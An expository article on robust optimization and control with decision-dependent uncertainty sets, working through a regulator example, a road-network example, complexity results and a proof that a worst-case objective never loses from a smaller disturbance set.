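# Decision-dependent uncertainty sets and the incentive to eliminate sources of disturbance

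## Worst-case control with a fixed disturbance set

Robust control and robust optimization are branches of applied mathematics that deal with decisions under uncertainty without assigning probabilities to what might happen. The decision maker specifies the values the unknown quantities could take, finds each available action's worst outcome across those values, and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) list uses in finance, energy, supply chains and healthcare, and date the first published study of robust optimization to 1973.

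Mathematicians call the set of values a disturbance can take an uncertainty set, and the classical theory treats it as fixed. Many real decisions change it. For example, a plant manager who replaces an erratic pump then faces a narrower range of flows. An uncertainty set that varies with the decision is called decision-dependent. It lets the agent improve its worst case by reducing or eliminating the source of a disturbance, as well as by coping with the disturbance itself. It is easiest to judge whether a worst-case objective rewards acting on the source by comparing with the classical problem, where the agent cannot do so.

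### The control problem

A controlled system is anything whose condition changes over time partly in response to chosen inputs, such as a water tank with a valve, a heated room or a warehouse that reorders stock. Its state is the set of numbers that describe its condition at a given moment. A feedback controller is a rule that repeatedly reads the state and sets the input. A disturbance is an input that the controller does not set and that moves the system away from its desired state, such as rain falling into the tank. The source of a disturbance is the thing, process or person that generates it. LTH's *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from the engineering faculty at Lund, distinguishes such disturbances from measurement noise, which corrupts the controller's reading of the state. Here the controller reads the state exactly, so there is no measurement noise.

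Let $s(t)$ be the state at time $t$, $u(t)$ the control input and $w(t)$ the disturbance. The designer specifies a set $W$ and requires the controller to be ready for any $w(t)$ in it. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps each observed state to an input. The problem over $N$ periods is then

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{w(0),\dots,w(N-1)\,\in\,W}\;\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\text{cost}\big(s(t+1)\big).$$

In the worst-case objective, the inner maximization finds a policy's highest total cost across all the disturbance sequences that $W$ allows. The outer minimization then selects the policy for which this highest cost is lowest. *Performance Bounds for Constrained Linear Min-Max Control* (2013) states the linear version in these terms.

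Researchers often describe the maximization as an opponent's move. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, present it as a game in which the decision maker moves first and an adversary then picks the most harmful scenario. *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (2023) also treats the disturbance as an adversary. The adversary is a device for calculating, and using it to work out how much rain a tank can take does not assume that the rain has any intent.

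### The regulator example

A one-variable system is enough to carry the argument. A regulator tries to hold a quantity $s$ at zero while two sources push it about:

$$s(t+1) = s(t) + u(t) + w_1(t) + w_2(t), \qquad |w_1(t)| \le 5,\quad |w_2(t)| \le 3.$$

The quantity starts at zero. In each of ten periods, the controller reads $s(t)$ and sets $u(t)$ to any number, without penalty, before the two disturbances arrive. The cost of the period is $|s(t+1)|$, the quantity's distance from zero at the end of the period.

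The best policy is $u = -s$, which cancels whatever deviation has built up. Let $m = s(t) + u(t)$ be the point at which the controller has placed the system before the disturbances arrive. Together the two sources can shift the system by anything from $-8$ to $8$. The adversary pushes it further from zero, so the worst cost of the period is $|m| + 8$. The controller can't reduce the 8, but it can make $m$ zero by choosing $u = -s$.

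Backward induction shows that minimizing the worst cost in each period also minimizes the worst total. In the last period the worst cost is 8 from any starting state, since the controller can always return to zero first. In the ninth period, the worst future cost is therefore 8 whatever the controller does now, so it again minimizes $|m| + 8$ by choosing $m = 0$. The same argument applies to each earlier period, so the worst remaining cost with $k$ periods to go is $8k$. Over ten periods the worst total is 80, and no policy guarantees less.

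Feedback already reduces the worst-case total from 440 to 80. Without it, the controller would have to commit to all ten inputs at the start, and the adversary could push by 8 in the same direction every period. The deviations would accumulate as 8, 16, 24 and so on up to 80, for a total of 440. No fixed plan has a lower worst case, because any plan that does better against a steady push in one direction does at least as much worse against a steady push in the other. Basic robust optimization has this committed form. Gorissen and colleagues give as its first assumption that the decision variables are "here and now" decisions, which take their values before the data become known, and they describe an adjustable variant that relaxes it. The regulator with feedback is adjustable in this sense. The remaining deviation of 8 per period comes from the disturbance that arrives after the controller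 has moved.

### Box and budgeted sets

The set in the regulator example is a box, meaning that each disturbance has its own range and any combination of values within those ranges can occur. The worst case over a box is simple to calculate because each disturbance's worst case can be found separately. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general calculation. If parameter $j$ may deviate by at most $\delta_j$, and a deviation of one unit changes the outcome by $x_j$, the worst total effect is $\sum_j \delta_j |x_j|$. Both disturbances have weight one in the regulator, so the sum is 5 + 3 = 8.

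A box also assumes the worst everywhere at once. With two sources that may be reasonable. With a hundred it usually looks excessive, because, as Gorissen and colleagues point out, there is little chance that all the parameters take their worst values together. In papers of 2003 and 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a remedy, the budgeted uncertainty set. Each parameter may still deviate within its own range, but a number $\Gamma$, the budget, caps the total deviation, with each deviation measured as a fraction of its range. For the regulator the extra condition is

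$$\frac{|w_1|}{5} + \frac{|w_2|}{3} \le \Gamma.$$

At $\Gamma = 0$ no parameter deviates. At $\Gamma = 2$, the number of parameters, the cap has no effect and the uncertainty set is the full box. Between these values, the adversary must choose how to divide a limited budget. With $\Gamma = 1$ it puts the whole budget on the first source, where one unit produces a push of 5, compared with 3 from the second, and the worst ten-period total under $u = -s$ is 50. With $\Gamma = 1.5$ it adds half of the second source's range, for a push of 6.5 per period and a total of 65. The policy $u = -s$ remains the best for every $\Gamma$ because the possible pushes stay symmetric about zero.

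A probability bound can guide the choice of $\Gamma$. If $L$ parameters vary independently within their ranges around a mean of zero, a decision that satisfies a linear constraint for every member of the budgeted set violates it with probability at most $\exp(-\Gamma^2/2L)$. Gorissen and colleagues report this bound and note that sharper ones exist. For a hundred parameters and a budget of 30, it is about 1 per cent, so the designer can ignore most of the box and still be fairly safe. For the regulator's two sources and a budget of 1, it is 78 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring. Budgets are useful when there are many small independent influences to average out.

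The budget above applies within each period. A designer can instead cap the whole run, which gives the adversary different options. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) compares a separate bound at every step with a single bound on the disturbance's total energy, the sum of its squares over time. In the regulator, the steady push of 8 uses an energy of 640 over ten periods. If the only limit were a total of 640, the worst ten-period cost would still be 80, which the adversary reaches by spreading the energy evenly. But it could also use all the energy in one period, with a push of about 25. Mannini and Rawlings object that a shared total treats the disturbance as an agent that knows how much energy it has used and plans the rest, which weather and measurement errors don't do. They prefer step-by-step bounds for most practical work, and the regulator example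 uses them.

H-infinity control, the best-known worst-case method in control engineering, grew out of the total-energy version in the 1980s. It bounds the ratio of the energy of the output that the designer wants to keep small to the energy of the disturbance that caused it. The designer picks a level $\gamma$ and looks for a controller that keeps this ratio at or below $\gamma^2$ for every disturbance sequence of finite energy. *Beyond Quadratic Costs* (2025) sets out the problem for a given $\gamma$ and relates the existence of such a controller to a Riccati recursion, a matrix equation solved backwards in time. In the regulator, if the combined push $w_1 + w_2$ counts as the disturbance, $u = -s$ makes each deviation equal to the push just before it, and the ratio is exactly 1. No controller can guarantee a lower ratio, because the adversary can always push in the direction in which the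 system would already deviate. Doubling every disturbance doubles every deviation and leaves the ratio unchanged.

### Why the designer fixes the set

In all these versions, $W$ is fixed before the controller is chosen, partly because $W$ works as a specification. Gorissen and colleagues give the standard assumption that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when", the data fall inside the prespecified set. Similarly, an engineer who rates a bridge for 40 tonnes guarantees it only up to that load. Electropedia, the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, contains a similar idea. It defines the *range of the disturbance variable* (2013) as the range within which the disturbance may vary without harming the functioning of the control system, so the system's tolerance determines the range. If $W$ is a specification, a controller that met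 its target by making $W$ smaller would seem to have weakened the specification instead of satisfying it.

The other part is computational. A requirement that must hold at every point of a box amounts to infinitely many requirements. The sum $\sum_j \delta_j |x_j|$ replaces them with a single safety margin, and because the $\delta_j$ are constants, a linear problem stays linear. If the ranges depend on the decision, each term of the margin becomes a product of two quantities that the decision maker chooses, and the problem is no longer linear. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) cites a proof that even linear problems with sets bounded by linear inequalities and the simplest kind of dependence are NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves all large instances in reasonable time.

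A fixed set does not guarantee an easy problem, though. Fairbrother and colleagues note that when the set is a plain list of scenarios, all non-trivial combinatorial problems, such as choosing a route or a schedule, become NP-hard. With a budgeted set, the robust problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the original problem can. A fixed set can also simplify feedback control, as in the backward calculation that gave 80 for the regulator. That calculation needed only one line per period because the adversary had the same options at every step, whatever had happened earlier.

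### Two readings of the set

The inequality $|w_1| \le 5$ may mean that the first source has a definite value, which the designer knows only to be between $-5$ and $5$. Or it may mean that the source can vary across that range from one period to the next, however well anyone understands it. The same mathematics can handle both cases. *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* uses one form of constraint for both bounded disturbances and unknown system parameters.

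The difference shows up as soon as the controller can learn. Suppose that both sources push by constant amounts, unknown at the start. After one period, the controller can calculate the combined push exactly by subtraction from how far the state moved. From then on it can set $u$ to cancel both the deviation and the next push, which keeps the state at zero. The worst total is 8, all of it from the first period. If the sources can instead push by any amount within their ranges each period, past pushes don't help predict the next one. The worst total is then 80, even with the same bounds of 5 and 3, because the controller must handle a larger set of sequences.

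Measurement can therefore reduce ignorance without changing the thing measured, but it cannot reduce a source's range. A controller that knew everything about an erratic pump except its next move would still face the full 5, and only a change to the pump or its connection with the tank could lower it. The load-rating analogy is weaker here because repairing a pump changes what the tank will receive, whereas repainting a sign doesn't change the traffic. The regulator example follows the second reading, in which 5 and 3 describe what the two sources can do.

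### The assumption in the notation

Under either reading, the classical problem treats $W$ as exogenous, meaning that the set is the same whatever the agent does. The engineering definition of a disturbance includes this assumption. Electropedia's entry *disturbance variable* (2013) defines the term as an "undesired, independent and mostly unpredictable input variable acting from the outside". Applied work tends to make the same assumption. According to *On Decision-Dependent Uncertainties in Power Systems with High-Share Renewables* (2025), power-system models typically treat forecast errors, equipment failures and market prices as independent of the operator's decisions. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) finds that the assumption is also common in distributionally robust optimization, a related method that guards against the worst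 probability distribution, and judges that it rarely holds in practice.

The assumption that the controller cannot change the disturbance set is easy to miss because it is only implicit in the notation. The maximization runs over $w \in W$, and $W$ does not take the policy or the input as an argument, whereas a set written $U(x)$ would depend on the decision. In the regulator, $u$ affects only the state. However strongly the controller acts on $s$ in any of the ten periods, the first source can still disturb it by 5 and the second by 3.

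## Uncertainty sets that depend on the decision

Suppose now that the agent can act on the first source itself before the first period begins. Let $x$, between 0 and 1, be the share of that source's range that the agent eliminates. The regulator must then be ready for the disturbances in

$$U(x) = \{(w_1, w_2) : |w_1| \le 5(1-x),\; |w_2| \le 3\}.$$

At $x = 0$ this is the baseline set, the same box as before. At $x = 1$ the first source contributes nothing, which is removal. In general, let $c(x)$ be the cost of carrying out the decision and $f(x, w)$ the cost that disturbance $w$ causes once the decision is in place. The problem is then

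$$\min_{x}\;\Big[\,c(x) + \max_{w \in U(x)} f(x, w)\,\Big].$$

The classical problem is the special case in which $U(x)$ is the same set $W$ for every $x$, so a decision can affect the outcome only through $f$. For example, building higher walls on a water tank affects the outcome through $f$, while adding a lid to keep out rain affects it through $U$.

The guarantee now covers only the disturbances in $U(x)$ at the chosen $x$, so its reliability depends on how accurately the designer has modeled the effect of actions on the source.

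### Timing, probabilities and range

Decisions can influence uncertainty without changing the range of possible outcomes. In *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, Rahimian and Mehrotra adopt a distinction between decisions that affect when uncertainty resolves and those that affect the probabilities of outcomes. They add that either kind may also change which outcomes are possible.

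The literature review in Luo and Mehrotra's *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) contains examples of two ways a decision can affect uncertainty. In a line of work on offshore oil and gas planning, a company learns what a field holds only after installing a facility there, so the decision to build affects when the company learns the field's size but not the size itself. In a study of disaster relief, investing in a transport network lowers the probability that a link will fail, though any link still can.

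These differences matter for a worst-case objective. A lower probability of failure doesn't improve the worst case, because the adversary can still choose failure. Earlier information helps only if the agent can still act on it. A narrower range, which is the case $U(x)$ describes, takes options away from the adversary.

### Measuring a source and restricting it

Two different actions can produce the same $U(x)$. In the regulator, $x = 0.8$ cuts the first source's bound from 5 to 1. A damper fitted to the source could achieve this. An upstream gauge could have the same effect if it measured each push just before it arrived, with an error of at most 1. The controller would subtract the reading from its input, so only the error would disturb the state. With either device, the unpredictable push is at most 1 + 3 per period, and the regulator's worst ten-period total falls from 80 to 40.

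With the gauge, the source still pushes by up to 5. With the damper, it no longer can. That difference may be important to anyone else who depends on the source, but it appears nowhere in the optimization problem, which contains only the bound of 1. (The equivalence does rely on the regulator's free inputs. If large inputs were costly, the gauge would be worth less than the damper.)

Published models combine the two in the same way. Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, use one family of sets to model both strengthening fragile roads and paying for more accurate measurements. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* uses one budgeted set to model investment in roads, better packaging of goods and research into a financial asset.

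The shared set doesn't suit every kind of information. Strengthening a road can guarantee that its delay stays below 10 per cent, whereas a traffic report may reveal a delay of 50 per cent. The report is useful because the driver can then take another road, and a model needs a later decision to represent that choice. Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming*, mention a separate model for this purpose, decision-dependent information discovery, in which the decision maker chooses which uncertain quantities to query. The gauge in the regulator avoids the problem because its readings arrive before the controller moves.

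### A shortest-path example

Nohadani and Sharma illustrate the effect of $U(x)$ with a small road network. A planner wants the shortest route from A to B, but roads may turn out longer than expected. A road $e$ with nominal length $\bar d_e$ has actual length $\bar d_e(1 + 0.5\,w_e)$, where $w_e$ lies between 0 and 1, so it can lengthen by up to half. The set is budgeted, and the $w_e$ of all the roads together add up to at most 1. The planner may also pick one road and reduce its maximum $w_e$ from 1 to 0.2, free of charge. Writing $x_e = 1$ for the chosen road and $x_e = 0$ for the others gives

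$$U(x) = \Big\{w : 0 \le w_e \le 1 - 0.8\,x_e \text{ for every road } e,\;\; \sum_e w_e \le 1\Big\}.$$

Three routes are enough to show what happens.

| Route (nominal road lengths) | Nominal length | Worst case, no reduction | Worst case, best road reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C–B (31, 64) | 95 | 127 | 113.8 |
| A–E–F–G–H–B (15.3, 23, 20.6, 25.5, 13) | 97.4 | 110.15 | 109.15 |
| A–E–C–B (15.3, 16, 64) | 95.3 | 127.3 | 108.1 |

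Nohadani and Sharma report worst cases of 127, 110.15 and 108.1, and the others follow from the same formula. They also give 108.5 for the last route in their text, but the lengths add up to 108.1.

Without a reduction, the nominally shortest route, A–C–B, is vulnerable because the adversary can use its whole budget on the long road C–B and add 32. The classical robust choice is the route through F, G and H. Its longest road is 25.5, so the adversary can add at most 12.75.

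If the planner reduces the uncertainty of C–B, the adversary can add only 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 there. It uses the remaining 0.8 of its budget on the next longest road. On A–C–B, that road has length 31, and the adversary adds 12.4 to it. Going through E replaces this road with two roads of lengths 15.3 and 16. The detour adds 0.3 to the nominal length, but the remaining budget now adds only 6.4, so the worst case is 95.3 + 6.4 + 6.4 = 108.1.

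The route that is best after reduction has the highest worst case before it. A planner who first chose the most robust route and then strengthened whichever road on it helped most would lower the worst case only to 109.15. The planner therefore has to choose the route and the road to strengthen together, which is the practical reason for putting $U(x)$ inside the optimization.

Nohadani and Sharma define the price of robustness as the increase in the objective from guarding against uncertainty, here 110.15 − 95 = 15.15. The benefit of interaction is how much influencing the uncertainty set then reduces the objective, here 110.15 − 108.1 = 2.05. If the planner could remove the uncertainty of C–B entirely, the worst case on A–E–C–B would be 103.3 and the benefit would be 6.85.

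### The general set and why it is hard

The set in the road example is one case of a polyhedral set, meaning a set bounded by linear inequalities. The general form in Nohadani and Sharma is

$$U(x) = \{w : Dw \le d + \Delta x\}.$$

Each row of $D$ and $d$ sets a linear limit on the disturbances, and the matrix $\Delta$ gives how much each decision moves each limit. For the road C–B, the limit is 1 and the entry in $\Delta$ is −0.8. The designer must estimate $\Delta$ from data or from knowledge of the application.

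Robust linear problems with a fixed polyhedral set are easy for a computer to solve. Nohadani and Sharma use 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, to show that this changes when the set depends on the decision. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

They convert an instance into a decision-dependent problem as follows. The decisions $p$, $q$, $r$ and so on are numbers between 0 and 1. Each clause $i$ has one disturbance $w_i$, which can be at most 1. For the clause above, the disturbance must also satisfy

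$$w_i \ge p, \qquad w_i \ge q, \qquad w_i \ge 1 - r.$$

The agent wants to maximize the worst-case sum of the $w_i$, so the adversary sets each $w_i$ to the lowest value allowed, which is the largest of $p$, $q$ and $1 - r$. This equals 1 only if $p = 1$, $q = 1$ or $r = 0$, meaning the clause is true. With $m$ clauses, the agent can achieve a worst-case sum of $m$ exactly when some assignment satisfies them all. Fractional decisions don't help, because a value such as 0.5 never brings any $w_i$ up to 1, and the agent can round it either way without lowering any $w_i$ that equals 1.

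A fast method for every decision-dependent linear problem would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known method does. In this construction, the agent succeeds by leaving each disturbance only one possible value, but finding a combination of decisions that does this for every disturbance is hard.

Nohadani and Sharma conclude that the problem is NP-complete. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, and a computer can quickly check a proposed answer to it, given suitable evidence. The reduction from 3-SAT proves only the first property. Whether the problem has the second depends on what kind of decision the agent is making.

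### Reformulation for yes-or-no decisions

The obstacle becomes visible when one tries to turn the problem into a form that standard software accepts. Suppose a plan $y$, such as a route, must satisfy $y \cdot w \le b$ for every $w$ in $U(x)$. This is the same as requiring that the maximum of $y \cdot w$ over the set be at most $b$. Linear programming duality replaces that maximum with a minimum:

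$$\max_{w}\{\,y \cdot w : Dw \le d + \Delta x\,\} \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\{\,\lambda \cdot (d + \Delta x) : D^{\top}\lambda = y\,\}.$$

Each limit on the disturbances has a multiplier $\lambda_j$, which measures how much the worst case would rise if that limit loosened by one unit. Every $\lambda$ that meets the conditions on the right gives an upper bound on the worst case, so the software needs to find only one that satisfies $\lambda \cdot (d + \Delta x) \le b$. Unless $\Delta$ is zero, this condition contains products $\lambda_j x_k$ of two unknowns.

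If $x_k$ can only be 0 or 1, a standard device known as the big-M method eliminates the product. A new variable $z$ takes its place, subject to

$$0 \le z \le M x_k, \qquad \lambda_j - M(1 - x_k) \le z \le \lambda_j,$$

where $M$ is a constant at least as large as any value that $\lambda_j$ needs to take. When $x_k = 0$, the first condition forces $z$ to be 0. When $x_k = 1$, the second forces it to equal $\lambda_j$. All the conditions are now linear, and the result is a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers handle routinely. They search through the yes-or-no choices and discard whole groups of them with the help of bounds, which they calculate by temporarily allowing fractional values of $x_k$. The big-M conditions make these bounds weak, and this slows the search.

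Nohadani and Sharma found a better formulation for decisions that only lower the upper limits of disturbances. In the road example, it divides the $w_e$ of C–B into a basic part of up to 0.2 and an extra part of up to 0.8. If the planner reduces the road's uncertainty, the extra part stays in the set but no longer adds any length. The set is therefore the same whatever the planner decides, and the decision appears only in the formula for the length. With $n$ disturbances, this formulation needs $1 + 2n$ linear conditions, compared with $1 + 4n$ for the standard method. On random networks of 50 to 300 nodes, its solution time grew more slowly with network size than the standard method's did.

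The proof that the two versions give the same answer also shows that capping a disturbance has the same worst case as making the system immune to everything above the cap. The optimization therefore distinguishes the two only if their costs differ, as with the gauge and the damper.

### What computers can solve

Poss and colleagues classify these problems systematically. Their results for a single decision, with no later reaction to the disturbance, include the following.

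| Decision variables | Fixed set, continuous disturbances | $U(x)$, continuous disturbances | $U(x)$, whole-number disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, bounded | P | ∃ℝ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whole numbers, bounded | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whole numbers, unbounded | NP-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. An ∃ℝ-complete problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which researchers widely believe to be harder than anything in NP. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, where even checking a proposed decision can require a difficult search through the disturbances. No algorithm can answer every case of an undecidable problem.

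If the decisions are bounded whole numbers, which include all yes-or-no decisions, and the disturbances are continuous, the problem is NP-complete whether or not the uncertainty set depends on the decision. This is because once $x$ is given, the products $\lambda_j x_k$ become linear and the rest is easy to check. An agent that must decide whether to act on each of several sources therefore faces a problem in the same complexity class as an agent making yes-or-no choices with a fixed set.

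The large jump in complexity, from P to ∃ℝ-complete, occurs when the agent chooses on a continuous scale how much to reduce each source, because the products then remain. But Poss and colleagues find that the problem stays in NP, even for continuous decisions, if there is only one uncertain constraint and the decision moves only the limits $d + \Delta x$.

These classes describe the hardest instances. To measure performance on typical ones, *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* tested two approaches on shortest-path, knapsack and portfolio problems, with 100 instances of each and a two-hour limit per instance. One approach was the duality method above. The other treated the problem as bilevel, where a leader chooses $x$ and a follower then makes its own best choice, here the worst disturbance in $U(x)$. With continuous budgeted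 sets, duality did better on all three problems and solved 17 more of the shortest-path instances, but it solved only one network with 275 nodes.

Nohadani and Sharma used networks of up to 300 nodes, but they set the penalty for each reduction at only 1. The later study found that the best solution at this penalty reduced almost every road on the route, while at a penalty of 5 it reduced none. A reduction in these tests saved at most a tenth of a road's nominal length, so at a penalty of 5 it could improve the solution only on roads longer than 50, which were rare in the networks. The researchers set the penalty at 4 so that the best solutions would usually include some reductions. Their results are therefore a fair test of the software, but they don't indicate how often reducing uncertainty is worthwhile in practice.

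The study also covers all-or-nothing disturbances, where a decision either eliminates the disturbance to a parameter or leaves the parameter fully exposed. The instances here were far smaller. With budgeted sets, the bilevel solver MibS solved 95 of 100 networks, none with more than 20 nodes. Yasol, a solver designed for a wider range of problems, solved 29 or 32, depending on the formulation. On the knapsack problem, MibS solved only 36 instances, the largest with 50 items.

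A planner can avoid this difficulty for budgeted removal with a whole-number budget. The adversary does best by using one full unit of the budget on each of the unprotected parameters that would do the most damage, so allowing fractional disturbances doesn't change the worst case. The planner can then use the continuous set and the duality method. The small sizes are more informative about sets without this structure.

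A decision can also enlarge the uncertainty set. In the study's knapsack uncertainty sets, the adversary's total budget grows with the number of roads, items or assets chosen, so a plan with more components is exposed to more disturbance. The agent can't protect any single component in this model, so it can reduce its exposure only by choosing fewer components.

### Ambiguity sets that depend on the decision

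Distributionally robust optimization, which guards against the worst distribution instead of the worst single outcome, can also take decisions into account. Luo and Mehrotra set out the problem:

$$\min_{x}\;\Big[\,c(x) + \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(x, w)\big]\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions the agent must be prepared for, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average under distribution $P$. Luo and Mehrotra adapt five common types of ambiguity set. Two limit the distribution's moments, such as its mean and variance. The other three contain every distribution within a certain distance of a reference distribution, and differ in how they measure distance. The Wasserstein metric, for example, measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A decision may shift the reference distribution or change the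 permitted distance. Duality still applies and again produces products of unknowns.

With this objective, the agent can benefit from a lower probability of failure, which made no difference under the pure worst case. Although the reformulations assume a fixed, finite list of scenarios, a decision can still eliminate one by forcing its probability to zero.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (September 2026) test how much a planner loses by ignoring the dependence. In their main experiment, a version of the newsvendor problem, a retailer with a limited budget sets prices and stock levels for three products. Raising the price of one product lowers its own average demand and raises the demand for similar products. One model uses an ambiguity set whose mean and variance depend on the prices, while the other ignores the effect of prices. They fitted both models to 25 training samples of 100 demand scenarios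 and compared the resulting decisions on fresh test data. In a second experiment, on where to open service facilities, demand depends on how close customers are to the facilities.

The decision-dependent model reduced out-of-sample cost, the cost on the fresh data, by up to 11 per cent for the retailer and up to 7 per cent for the facilities. In the retail problem, it also reduced post-decision disappointment, the amount by which out-of-sample cost exceeds predicted cost, by up to 65 per cent. Part of this reduction occurred because the model tended to predict higher costs.

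These figures may be optimistic. The researchers generated the retail test data from the same relation between price and demand that the decision-dependent model assumes. A real retailer would have to estimate that relation and could get it wrong. The retail charts also plot the upper ends of 95 per cent confidence intervals for the difference between the models, which can be positive even when there is no difference.

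The better solutions took longer to compute. On the medium and large instances, run times were 2 to 25 times longer for the retail problem and 2 to 12 times longer for the facilities. On instances with three products and 5,000 scenarios, the researchers' algorithm needed around 25 minutes, and a commercial solver applied directly finished none of them within an hour. Both methods solved the version that ignores prices in under a minute on average.

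The retailer's savings came mainly from the effect of prices on average demand. The savings grew as the researchers strengthened that effect, but hardly changed when the researchers strengthened the effect of prices on the spread of demand. The experiment is therefore good evidence for modelling how decisions shift a distribution, but weak evidence about the value of narrowing it.

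## Why a worst-case objective pays for a smaller set

When an agent with a worst-case objective can shrink its uncertainty set, the value of the smaller set is never negative. A two-line proof establishes this for sets and cost functions of any shape. The size of the gain depends on how the sources of disturbance combine, how long the effect lasts and what limits the system must respect.

### The nested-set argument

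Let $V(U)$ be the lowest worst-case cost that the agent can guarantee against the uncertainty set $U$:

$$V(U) = \min_{\pi}\;\max_{w \in U}\; f(\pi, w).$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy and $w$ stands for everything the disturbances do over the whole run. Suppose that a second set $U'$ lies inside $U$, so that every member of $U'$ is also a member of $U$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy against $U$. Then

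$$V(U') \;\le\; \max_{w \in U'} f(\pi^*, w) \;\le\; \max_{w \in U} f(\pi^*, w) \;=\; V(U).$$

The first inequality holds because the agent can still use $\pi^*$ against $U'$, and the best policy against $U'$ does at least as well. The second holds because an adversary restricted to $U'$ has fewer options.

Ley, Marx and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Robust Optimization Under Controllable Uncertainty*, for a model in which the agent incurs a "query cost" to narrow the interval around each uncertain parameter. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) gives a version for constraints. As the assumed level of uncertainty falls, more decisions satisfy the constraints for every member of the set, so the best of them cannot get worse.

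This is a theorem, and it holds without probabilities or convexity as long as the cost function and the available policies stay the same and the new set lies inside the old one. Removing a pump that the controller also uses to drain the tank would break the first condition. Removing a source that always pushes by between 2 and 8 would break the second, because it leaves a push of 0, which the old range did not contain. In that case, the agent has to compare the two worst cases directly.

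If the smaller set costs $c$ to obtain, the agent's total becomes $c + V(U')$, which is lower than $V(U)$ exactly when

$$c < V(U) - V(U').$$

In *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, Bomze and Gabl (2020) state the same rule for investments that change the uncertainty set: the expense must not exceed the improvement in the worst case. The rule assumes that the agent knows the expense in advance and can measure it in the same units as the worst-case cost. For the regulator, removing the first source lowers the worst ten-period total from 80 to 30, so the agent will pay up to 50. The value of any programme of reductions is also limited, because Ley and colleagues show that the total can't fall below what the agent would pay if all the uncertainty disappeared free of charge. For the regulator that is zero, so all possible reductions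 together are worth at most 80.

The inequality also holds when a designer assumes less uncertainty without changing anything in the world. It is therefore a reason to act on a source only if $U(x)$ correctly describes what the source can do after the action.

The worst case can improve even if the set doesn't shrink. In an example by Bomze and Gabl, a traveller chooses among three roads, each of which costs between 4 and 5. One investment changes the ranges to 3–4, 2–4 and 3–5. Another changes them to 2–5, 2–5 and 1–4. Either investment lowers the best available worst case from 5 to 4, although five of the six new ranges are wider than the old ones. Only the upper end of each range affects the objective, and nesting each new range inside the old one is a convenient way to ensure that this end does not rise.

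### When the gain is more than zero

Under the theorem, the gain can be zero. It must be positive if $U'$ excludes every disturbance that does the most damage to $\pi^*$ and some member of $U'$ attains the new maximum, because the second inequality is then strict.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because shrinking the set can make a different plan the best one. The road network of the previous section is an example. Without any reduction, the planner takes the route through F, G and H, which does not use the road C–B at all. Suppose that the planner can lower the maximum deviation on C–B from 1 to some smaller number $\kappa$. The worst case on the route A–E–C–B is then

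$$95.3 + 32\kappa + 8(1-\kappa) = 103.3 + 24\kappa,$$

since the adversary adds $32\kappa$ on C–B and spends the rest of its budget on the road of length 16. Among the three routes in the table, this one becomes the best when $\kappa$ falls below about 0.285. Lowering $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.3 is therefore worth nothing, whereas lowering it to 0.2 or 0 brings the earlier benefits of 2.05 and 6.85. A planner who tested only small reductions would conclude that C–B was not worth touching.

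Whether protection helps is easier to test when the agent responds after the damage. In *An Exact Method for Fortification Games*, Leitner, Ljubić and colleagues (2021) study problems in which a defender protects some assets, an attacker damages some of the others within a budget, and the defender then makes the best of what remains. The final cost of each attack already reflects the defender's best response, so if the worst attack hits none of the protected assets, the attacker can still carry it out and the protection doesn't lower the final cost. Leitner and colleagues also prove that protecting assets inside the worst attack can lower the final cost by no more than the combined damage those assets would have suffered. A planner who commits to a route in advance can't rely on this test, because each route has its own worst case.

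In the regulator, $u = -s$ remains the best policy after every reduction considered below, as it did under a budget. A reduction therefore yields a positive gain exactly when it lowers the largest possible combined push.

### The price of a bound

Linear programming duality assigns a multiplier to each limit that defines the uncertainty set. Economists call this multiplier the limit's dual price. It is the most the agent would give up, per unit, to tighten the limit slightly.

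*Robust Distribution Network Reconfiguration Using Mapping-based Column-and-Constraint Generation* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a local electricity network. The operator can cap the output of renewable generators by installing storage that absorbs the excess, and each cap becomes an upper limit in the uncertainty set. The multiplier on a cap measures how sensitive the worst-case cost is to it. A standard condition called complementary slackness makes the multiplier zero unless the worst case lies at the cap, so slightly tightening a cap that the worst case does not reach does not reduce the worst-case cost.

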